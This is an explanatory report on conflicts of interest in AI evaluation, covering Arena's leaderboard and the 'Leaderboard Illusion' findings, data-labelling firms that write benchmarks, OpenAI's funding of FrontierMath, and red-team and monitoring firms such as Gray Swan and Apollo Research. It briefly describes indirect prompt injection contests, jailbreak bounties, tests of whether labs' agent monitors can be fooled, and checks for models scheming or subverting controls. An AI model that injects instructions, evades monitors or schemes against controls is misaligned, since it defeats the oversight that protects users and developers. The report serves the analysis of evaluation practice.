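Blind voting prevents people from rewarding a famous name, and visitors keep bringing new questions. But the votes measure which answer people like, and a voter may prefer a confident, well-presented answer that is wrong. A high score is also weak evidence that a model is safe.

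Arena became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million that May, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, which had also backed Promptfoo, has invested in the labs OpenAI and Mistral. Since September 2025 Arena has sold evaluations to labs and other businesses, which receive detailed results from its voters and samples of the data behind them. Some of its customers are therefore companies it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but doesn't show that anyone can buy a better position.

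### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known evidence that labs could gain an unfair advantage dates from before Arena began selling these evaluations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let a handful of labs privately test several unreleased variants of a model and withhold the disappointing scores. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

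The researchers also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the voting data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena showed the big labs' models to voters more often and removed fewer of them from the site.

The researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data and measured how often it won on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena users' prompts. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model did no better on a test of general knowledge, so the training had apparently made its answers more appealing to Arena's voters without making it more capable in general.

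Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a lab whose models Arena ranked, so they had an interest in the outcome. Working there also let them check part of the argument directly by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069.

Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that any provider could submit models for testing, and that one lab's decision to submit more of them was not unfair to the others. It also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. The central disagreement was over labs picking their best variant. Arena argued that this is ordinary product development because variants differ in quality, while Singh and colleagues argued that some of the winner's lead is luck.

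### How much luck is worth

Both things can be true. Suppose a lab submits ten variants of equal quality, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. (By the formula above, this is roughly the variation in a score based on about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents.) Each score is accurate on average, but the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the lab publishes only the best result, it gains an average of about 15 points from luck alone.

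| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

Going from one variant to ten helps far more than going from ten to 27. Even a 20-point gain would bring only about three extra wins per hundred votes, but near the top of the table, where several models may be within a few points of one another, it can decide which one ranks first.

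New votes reduce the advantage. If the chosen variant receives as many votes after release as before, and Arena averages the two sets, about half the gain remains. If Arena counts only votes cast after release, none of the gain remains. Real variants also differ in quality, so some of a winner's lead will be deserved, though the calculation can't measure how much.

Arena changed several of its rules in response. It now states that labs may test multiple variants and marks which models it has retired. It has also promised a new method for deciding how often each model appears. When a lab has tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena labels the released model's score provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. This reduces the problem, but a lab can still test ten variants without the label, and by the calculation above, ten is enough to get most of the benefit.

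A separate dispute over Llama 4 had already led Arena to tighten its policy. In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version tuned for conversation had placed second. The version the public could download ranked far lower when Arena tested it. The voting had worked as intended, but the model it placed second was not available to the public.

### Selling analysis instead of votes

Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of tests itself, combines the scores into an index, and publishes the results free alongside each model's price and speed. It earns money from businesses that subscribe to its more detailed research and from companies, including AI developers, that commission private tests. It says nobody can pay for a place in the public rankings.

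Because Artificial Analysis chooses the tests, a lab can't gain from lucky votes as it could on Arena. But the ranking depends more on the firm's own judgement, since adding a coding test to the index or giving it more weight could move one lab above another. Labs can also train towards tests whose contents are public. And a company may serve a better version of its model to a known tester than to everyone else. Artificial Analysis tries to reduce this risk by buying access through accounts that don't carry its name.

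Like Arena, it depends on labs partly for money, but its subscribers use the rankings to choose a model and so have good reason to want them accurate. The more of its income comes from those subscribers, the less it would lose by offending a lab. Some data-labelling firms also publish leaderboards, but labs are their main customers, so they have more to lose by offending one.

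## What happens when firms that sell training data also write the tests?

Data-labelling firms first hired large numbers of contractors to label text and images, which labs used to train their models. As models improved, labs wanted harder material, and the firms began recruiting nurses, historians and people with doctorates to write and grade it. One expert annotation can cost up to $100, according to Verdict.

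A lawyer who writes answers about contracts for a lab to train on could also write contract questions for a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A firm that sells training data already has the recruiters, grading instructions and quality checks to produce a benchmark, so running a leaderboard costs it relatively little and advertises its expertise to labs. But the firm is then ranking models that its customers built, in some cases with data it sold them.

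### How customers could gain an advantage

Bansal and Maini (2024) gave an early statement of the problem in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. They accept the case for keeping test questions private but worry about firms that supply both the training data and the test.

A firm that sells training data and also writes tests has a financial reason to design tests that suit its customers' models. It could do this without falsifying scores, by choosing which subjects to test. It could also sell a lab training tasks that closely resemble its test questions, and the lab's model would then score well without being more capable in general.

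The third risk can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Annotators develop preferences about what a good answer looks like, and a model trained on their answers learns to match those preferences. If the same annotators later grade that model against others, they may favour it even if they don't know which model wrote which answer.

Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary companies, using GPT-4o as the annotators at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the annotators at the other. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy's answers were better. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred it only 39% of the time. On a scale like Arena's, switching judges moved each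 copy's score by about 44 points, more than twice what a lab could expect to gain on Arena by luck from testing 27 equally good variants.

The researchers' separate "self-bias" figures for the two judges, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, come from the same net shift of 93 verdicts, divided by different totals. The experiment therefore produced only one measurement of bias, and the gap between the figures isn't evidence that the two judges work differently, as the researchers suggested it might be. The experiment also can't show which judge was closer to the truth, since the copy trained on Claude's answers may actually have been better. It makes the good-faith risk plausible, but the size of the effect at a real firm could be quite different, because human annotators probably vary more in taste than a single language model does.

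### Scale AI before the Meta deal

Bansal and Maini's main example was Scale AI, a data-labelling company founded in 2016 whose customers included Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), had recently launched leaderboards based on private questions written by experts. SEAL also helped make tests that others use, including Humanity's Last Exam, which it created with the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

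In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale said that SEAL and the institute would develop tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could volunteer to have Scale test their models, and could choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing operations.

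Joint design gave the government some influence over the questions, which should have made it harder for Scale to favour its customers. But a lab could still buy training data from Scale, take Scale's test and keep a poor result private. In its announcement, Scale did not mention its data customers or explain how it would separate its data business from its testing business.

### Meta's stake and the labs' reaction

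Four months later Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the shares carried no votes and that the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Meta therefore could not use its shares to direct Scale's leaderboards, but it had a large financial interest in a company that ranked its competitors. It also had a link to Scale's board, because Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence but remained a Scale director.

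Other labs reacted quickly. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, first signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within days an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal because it needed more specialised expertise, so the deal may have had little to do with the decision.

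The press reported that labs feared Meta would learn their plans, because the data a lab orders can reveal what it is working on. Labs could protect themselves by buying data elsewhere. People who relied on Scale's leaderboards weren't its customers, so they had no similar remedy if they doubted its neutrality.

Governments kept working with Scale. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reported a US Defense Department deal worth up to $100 million, and in October Scale AI (2025) announced a partnership with South Korea's AI Safety Institute on evaluation. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with labs in 2026 to let the government evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

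### Scale AI now

Scale has become less of a data-labelling company. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that it took in almost $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million the year before, while shifting investment towards building AI applications for large companies and governments. That should make it less dependent on labs in general, but its ties to Meta remain close. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) reported in December that Wang was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, and that Meta was among Scale's customers. Francis deSouza has been Scale's chief executive since August.

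Scale still sells data to labs, though in December it cut dozens of jobs from the team responsible. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI and Google among the team's customers, which is hard to reconcile with the reports from 2025. The two labs may have kept or resumed some work with Scale, or the description may be out of date.

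Labs that left Scale still face this kind of conflict. Metz reported that OpenAI had come to rely more on suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts to help train models. Mercor also publishes a benchmark, the AI Productivity Index, which tests models on professional work in fields such as law and medicine. Mercor therefore ranks models built by its own customers.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

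A similar conflict can arise at a non-profit if a lab pays for the test. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a record score of about 25% for its o3 model. The same day, Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

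The following month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. These 50 formed a holdout set, test material kept from labs so that a model cannot have trained on it. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for this before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

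Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described their precautions, including signing non-disclosure agreements and not discussing problems by email. The post suggested that most of them believed only Epoch would have the answers. Some commenters objected that people who had contributed in order to track dangerous progress had instead given OpenAI a tool for speeding it up.

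Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments and wrote that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch later stated that the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor that the money came from an AI company, but did not.

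Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters wanted this in writing, but a written ban would not have removed the whole advantage. A lab could still build 30 experimental versions of a model, run each on the benchmark and develop only the best. It would then have used the test to improve its model without training on any of the problems, and its competitors could not do the same.

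The promised holdout set was also not ready in time to check OpenAI's record score of 25%. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote in January 2025 that Epoch was still developing the set and had not verified the score, although he personally believed it was legitimate. FrontierMath survived, and Epoch has since published separate results for the problems OpenAI can and cannot see. The economist Paul Romer therefore went too far in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* when he called the episode the benchmark's "collapse."

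### What the holdout results show

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the most detailed comparison. Tiers 1–3 are the main set of problems, and Tier 4 is a smaller, harder set.

| Problems | What OpenAI could see | Number | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Problems and solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | Problems only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | Problems and solutions | 28 | 25% |
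| Tier 4, held out | Neither | 20 | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, its model should have scored higher on those problems than on the others. It scored higher on them in Tiers 1–3 but lower in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

This is mildly reassuring, but the holdout sets are so small that a real ten-point advantage could easily go unnoticed. With 53 problems in one group and 237 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in five if the groups were equally difficult.

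The groups may not be equally difficult, either. On Tier 4, an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The held-out problems may be easier, which could hide any advantage from having seen the others. Testing a model from another lab that has seen neither group would help settle this. If its scores showed the same gap, difficulty would be the likely explanation.

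Epoch also found errors in 42% of the problems. In June 2026 it corrected 135 of them and removed 12 more, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The scores in the table come from the uncorrected version. Secrecy probably makes such errors harder to find, since fewer people can read the problems.

### Epoch's later practice

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Its FrontierMath pages now state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* discloses that Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. This is another possible conflict, because good news about AI progress could raise the value of those shares. Epoch reasons that the investments give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most.

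Epoch AI changed the ownership terms for its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* says Epoch alone owns the benchmark. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the problems, so there are no solutions to leak. A program called a verifier checks each proposed answer, and Epoch sells access to the verifiers to anyone who wants it. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

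This is a considerable improvement, because a competitor can buy the same access and a model that solves one of these problems has discovered something new, however much its developer practised. OpenAI no longer owns the test, though it is still a paying customer of an organisation that tests its models. In September Epoch added another benchmark of this kind, with 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

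Open problems work well in mathematics because a computer can often check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Doing the same for medical advice or legal reasoning would be much harder, because an expert has to judge what a good answer is.

### Why labs and evaluators need the same experts

Expertise of this kind is scarce, according to Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Their argument starts from what makes a question useful. If every leading model answers it correctly, or none does, it can't help to rank them. They write the usefulness of a question as

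*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far models or their developers have already been exposed to it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. As models improve, *c* rises, old questions lose their value and somebody has to write harder ones.

Few people can write hard questions, because it takes deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, a sense of where AI models fail and some skill in designing tests. Hiring more ordinary annotators doesn't help, because they mostly produce easy and medium questions. Esposito and Zhang therefore assume that the cost of a useful question rises faster and faster as models improve.

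They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average about 15% to 25% more per hour from AI work than from their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% in the upper quartile of task difficulty and credential scarcity, and close to zero for routine tasks. After the researchers controlled for field, credentials and experience, the premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was still 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

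The data come from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation and benefits if buyers think experts are scarce. The data cover both training tasks and test-writing, so they don't show how much people earn for writing benchmarks alone. The inconvenience of short-term work might explain part of the average premium, but it wouldn't easily explain why harder tasks pay so much more. The evidence for scarcity is fairly good, though it doesn't show how quickly higher pay would attract more people.

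Scarcity helps explain why evaluators end up dependent on labs or their suppliers. An evaluator has to compete for experts with much richer labs or hire through firms that already serve those labs. Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching its agreement with OpenAI. A LessWrong commenter, citing Epoch's job adverts, put the pay for FrontierMath at $300 to $1,000 per problem and the benchmark's total cost at $400,000 to $2 million. Many non-profits would consider that total large, though it is small for a lab.

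### Keeping training and testing apart

Bansal and Maini suggest borrowing a rule from finance, where firms must put barriers between divisions whose interests conflict. A data-labelling firm could use one group of experts to write training data and another to write and grade tests, with no access to each other's files. This would reduce overlap in questions and personal preferences. But both groups might follow the same company guidelines on what makes a good answer, and both would work for managers who want to keep the labs' business. The barrier would also be expensive in specialised fields, where a firm may know only a handful of suitable people.

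Holdout sets protect against leaked answers if they are large enough and the evaluator keeps replacing old questions. They don't prevent a biased choice of subjects or graders from favoring a familiar style. Testing can also leak the questions, because a model that runs on the lab's servers has to receive them there. Some labs offer customers a service that doesn't store what it receives, but outsiders have to trust that it works as described.

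Disclosure is the least demanding safeguard. Bansal and Maini propose that private evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties to the companies they rank. A useful statement from a data-labelling firm would name its customers and the subjects in which each had bought data, since a lab that bought only coding data has no obvious advantage on a medical test. Labs would probably resist this, because their orders reveal their plans. The right to disclose also has to be in the contract from the start, as the FrontierMath case shows, or the lab can decide when the public finds out.

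Esposito and Zhang would keep current questions secret but publish how the benchmark works, including who governs it, how it chooses experts, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. They also want the institution to be independent of the companies it tests and partly publicly funded.

Outside graders could check for the bias that Bansal and Maini simulated. A firm could give a sample of answers to experts who had never worked on its training data, without telling them which model wrote each answer. If its customers' models ranked lower under the new graders, the original ranking was probably due in part to shared taste. Even if the ranking stayed the same, the choice of questions could still favour a customer, so the outside experts would need to review the questions too.

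## Can a firm that sells services to a lab also assess it?

A data-labelling firm that ranks models can at least assign its data work and its testing to different people. This separation would be harder for companies that test models by attacking them or inspecting their inner workings, because building a better safeguard mostly requires knowing how the current one fails. Several of these companies already sell both attack testing and safeguards.

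### What the red-team firms sell

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded the security company Gray Swan, which offers three products. Arena, which is unrelated to the leaderboard company, is a community of people who compete to break AI models. Shade is a program that tries to break models automatically, and Cygnal monitors a model in live use and blocks attacks.

All three use the same knowledge of attacks. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* says the company trained Shade on attacks from Arena and that Cygnal draws on the same knowledge to recognise threats. Another investor writes in Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that Gray Swan's "product and its lab work are the same work".

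Labs mostly pay Gray Swan to attack their models. The Indie Feed's *AI Security* (2026), a summary of a talk by the company, reports that Gray Swan tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. Labs have also sponsored public contests, and according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, money from Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped raise the prize money for a challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute to $170,000. Other businesses buy Gray Swan's protection against attacks, which the data company Snowflake has built into its own AI products.

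Gray Swan also has a close tie to OpenAI. Pulse 2.0's *Gray Swan Raises $40 Million Series A To Scale AI Security Platform* names Kolter as Gray Swan's chief scientist, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes him as a member of OpenAI's board. Kolter has also served on the board committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI can still learn a lot from Gray Swan's attacks, but if Gray Swan publicly vouched for an OpenAI model, a reasonable outsider who knew of this tie would probably trust the verdict less.

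In a survey reply published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the cybersecurity company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), METR and Apollo Research as "independent third party labs" that had tested early versions of its o3 model. It pointed to the o3 system card for the findings. The label covers quite different funding arrangements, since METR refuses money from labs and Apollo Research accepts it.

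### Building, testing and vouching

A firm can help a lab build a safeguard, test the safeguard privately so the lab can fix it, or tell the public whether it works.

Private testing is useful even when the tester depends heavily on the lab, because the lab is paying to learn about weaknesses and a lenient test would waste its money. The firm can also report a weakness on the day it finds it, without worrying about who else will read the report. But outsiders can't treat this work as assurance, because they learn only what the lab chooses to release. A lab could commission five private tests and cite only the two that went well.

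The conflict of interest is worst when a firm builds a safeguard and then vouches for it, because the firm is judging its own work. If its staff find a fault, they have to admit that they sold something faulty, and the fee for the firm's next project may depend on what they report. Accountants learned about this conflict from the case of Arthur Andersen, which sold consulting to Enron while auditing its books.

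Even an honest firm would be badly placed to assess a lab that it also sells services to. Suppose there are 100 ways to get past a filter and the firm knows 90. It helps the lab block those 90, then reruns its attacks and truthfully reports that none succeeds, although ten ways in remain. A second firm that had independently learned 90 of the 100 would find, on average, nine of the remaining ten. Real red teams read the same papers, so their knowledge overlaps more than this and the second firm would find fewer than nine, but the first would find none unless it invented a new attack.

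This is a concern for Gray Swan's business customers because Shade and Cygnal both learn from Arena. When Shade tests a system that Cygnal protects, it is likely to miss some of the attacks that Cygnal misses. Shade adapts its attacks during a test, which should help somewhat.

The obvious remedy is to have one firm find and fix weaknesses and another report to the public, but there are few firms to choose from, and some share investors. Wing has backed both Gray Swan and Goodfire, which inspects models' internals, and Juniper Ventures has backed both Goodfire and Apollo Research.

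### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its first product, Ember, breaks a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas such as sarcasm or a request for code. The user can turn a feature up or down and see how the model's behaviour changes.

A red team can use this to provoke behaviour that ordinary prompts would not, and to find where a model keeps harmful knowledge. Goodfire worked with the red-teaming firm Haize Labs on this kind of probing. Contrary Research lists both Haize Labs and Apollo Research as early users of Ember, so one evaluator's tools can become part of another's work.

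Goodfire also helps build models. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform for training, debugging and monitoring them, and reports that the company used interpretability to halve the rate at which one language model made things up.

Goodfire's connection with Anthropic goes back almost to its founding in 2024. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), the venture firm first invested in Goodfire through a fund it runs jointly with Anthropic. Anthropic then put its own money into Goodfire's $50 million round in April 2025, its first direct investment in another company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that Anthropic considered interpretability research "among the best bets" for making models understandable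 and steerable.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as assessors that would work inside OpenAI. Goodfire's job, as described, differs from what most people would expect of an assessor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main objective of this work is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

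Goodfire will use its own platform to help OpenAI debug a training run, so its role is mostly building and private testing. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That is an inference, since OpenAI's description of the job doesn't mention a fee, but it fits the description well. Transluce, by contrast, undertakes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to review OpenAI's internal tests and give its views to both the company and the public.

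OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with the company several times during the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. They discussed a price at least four times the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued Goodfire in February. Its companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, described talks about "a possible acquisition or partnership". Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way. These details all come from press reports, whereas the companies themselves announced the investment and the assessment.

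Anthropic probably still owns part of Goodfire, though this is less certain, and the current size of any stake is unknown. The Information still called Goodfire "Anthropic-backed" when it reported the talks. Anthropic was not among the nine investors Goodfire named in its February 2026 round, but the list ended with "and others", and an investor that sits out a new round normally keeps its existing shares.

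Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the public announcements show that Anthropic invested in Goodfire and that OpenAI appointed it, but not that Anthropic has any control over it. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, would require Goodfire to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the lab it is assessing, but would not bar the assessment because of it.

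If Anthropic does hold a stake, the incentives conflict. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could benefit from damaging news about OpenAI's models. But as a shareholder, it would have profited from a sale of Goodfire to OpenAI, as would Goodfire's other owners. Goodfire also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer. There is no evidence that any of these incentives has affected Goodfire's work.

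Confidentiality may matter more in practice. Goodfire will see the inside of OpenAI's models while Anthropic, a competitor, probably owns some of Goodfire's shares. When Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, other labs reportedly stopped using Scale for fear of exposing their plans. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was public when OpenAI went ahead, so OpenAI presumably judged that it could control the risk. A small shareholder in a company does not normally see confidential information about that company's clients.

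### Apollo Research's monitoring product

Apollo Research sells monitoring software as well as evaluations. Its *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced Watcher, which looks for more than twenty kinds of failure in AI agents, including deception and dangerous code. Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes how Watcher compares each action a coding agent is about to take with what the person asked for. It blocks risky actions, such as an unrequested change to a live system, and gives a reason. It works with agents including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

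Apollo Research meanwhile tests the labs' models and reports on them publicly. Its *Scheming research* lists the system cards Apollo has contributed to, including the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo tested for deception and sabotage. Apollo also tests the labs' own monitors. In 2026 it ran a pilot against auto mode, which Anthropic uses to decide whether to allow Claude Code's next action, and another against auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. Apollo is now working with OpenAI to deal with the vulnerabilities it found, according to its *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*.

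These monitors do much the same work as Watcher. Apollo Research could gain from a harsh assessment, because a customer who reads that a lab's built-in monitor is easy to fool has a reason to buy a separate one. Its staff could also use what they learn from attacking a lab's monitor to improve their own. Apollo Research said in May that the research and product halves of its monitoring team "feed into each other", which is sensible engineering but makes it hard to maintain a barrier between them.

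Evaluators have other incentives to be lenient. Apollo Research's website carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. A firm that advertises a lab's praise would find it awkward to lose that lab's good opinion.

Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI could also come close to assessing its own fixes. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, including whether models try to subvert their controls during internal use and whether anyone reading their reasoning could detect it. If the assessment covers auto-review or other monitors that Apollo Research has helped to fix, it should disclose this in its public reports, and ideally different people would do that part. Its earlier joint work with OpenAI raises a milder version of the same concern, because Apollo Research tested OpenAI's training against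 scheming but did not design a product for the company.

### The firms' defence

Firms that sell to labs can fairly argue that repeated work makes them better at it. Gray Swan's Arena has produced over a million records of attacks, by Madrona's count, and the speaker in The Indie Feed's summary said that Shade had become "quite a bit better at breaking" models than humans. An evaluator that saw a frontier model once a year would struggle to match that experience. Labs also give deeper access to firms they know and trust, but readers of a public report need their own reasons to trust the firm.

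A second argument is that a firm with many clients does not depend on any one of them. FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier* reports that Gray Swan has more than 20 customers. If 20 customers paid equal amounts, losing one would cut revenue by 5%, but if three labs supplied half the revenue in equal shares, losing one of those labs would cut it by about 17%. Gray Swan also calls itself the company "Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab", so if it quarreled with one lab, it could lose a selling point with everyone else.

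Watcher may better protect Apollo Research's independence from labs, since its buyers include ordinary companies that use AI agents. Commercial products can therefore make an evaluator less dependent on labs while giving it a new commercial stake in its findings.

The firms' third argument is that a reputation for weak testing would ruin them. This is fairly convincing for safeguards that the public can attack, because if a firm vouches for a filter and strangers break it within a week, the failure will be public. It is much less convincing for claims about how a model behaved during training or inside the company, because outsiders may never be able to discover a mistake. The argument also depends on what the firm's customers want. Businesses that buy protection want it to work, but a lab seeking a public endorsement might prefer a tester known to be lenient.

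None of these arguments accounts for investors, who expect to make a profit, often by selling the company, and the labs are among the likely buyers. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, and The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. A lab can have some influence without making an offer, because the owners of a red-team firm can see what a lab might pay. Non-profits such as METR and Transluce have no shareholders who could profit from such a sale.

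## Who owns the transcripts of attacks on a model?

Labs and red-team firms keep much of what they know about attacks in transcripts. Each transcript covers one red-teaming attempt and contains what the tester wrote, how the model responded and a verdict on whether the attempt worked. If the model was acting as an agent, the transcript also shows the task and the agent's actions.

A lab can train its model on transcripts so that it resists similar attacks. Researchers can use them to check whether a reported attack worked, or try the same attacks on several models and compare the results. A criminal could copy the attacks. Transcripts of failed attempts are valuable too, because someone who sees only the successes can't tell whether an attack worked once in ten tries or once in a thousand.

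### From the tester to the public

In late 2025 Gray Swan ran a contest in indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reported that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They also described who received the data, which lets a reader trace most of a transcript's path.

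An entrant types an attack into Gray Swan's website, which passes it to the model and shows the entrant the response. Gray Swan has a copy from the start, and the entrant can keep one. If a lab hosts the model, the attack also passes through the lab's servers, and the lab can keep a copy unless it has agreed to delete it. When the entrant asks for a verdict, automated judges grade the attempt and Gray Swan adds the result to the record.

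After the contest, Gray Swan gave each partner lab the complete attack data for that lab's models and the open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received the data for all models. Gray Swan also selected 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark. It keeps nearly all of them private but offers to run the benchmark for others on request.

The public received 95 attacks, about 1% of the successful ones. All 95 had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and none had worked on a closed model. This was a cautious choice, but the public can learn little from the data about weaknesses in the closed models.

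Partner labs could study attacks on their own models and on other companies' open-weight models. Dziemian and colleagues describe no similar sharing with developers outside the partnership. Such a developer may never see the attacks that broke its own model, even though its competitors have them.

### What testers and customers agree to

Under the Arena terms posted in June 2025, people who enter Gray Swan's public contests grant Gray Swan "and its partners" an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share each entry for any purpose. The licence applies whether or not they win anything. It is broad enough to cover training a model or improving a product, and the terms don't define "partners". Entrants also can't discuss or share their jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) until Gray Swan has awarded all the prizes. The terms don't make the licence exclusive, so entrants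 can apparently publish their own attacks after that.

Lab bounties can be much more restrictive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get the model to answer all five biological safety questions. The participants' non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. OpenAI kept this requirement when it moved the programme to GPT-5.6. If a participant and OpenAI disagreed about how serious a weakness was, the public would probably never see the evidence.

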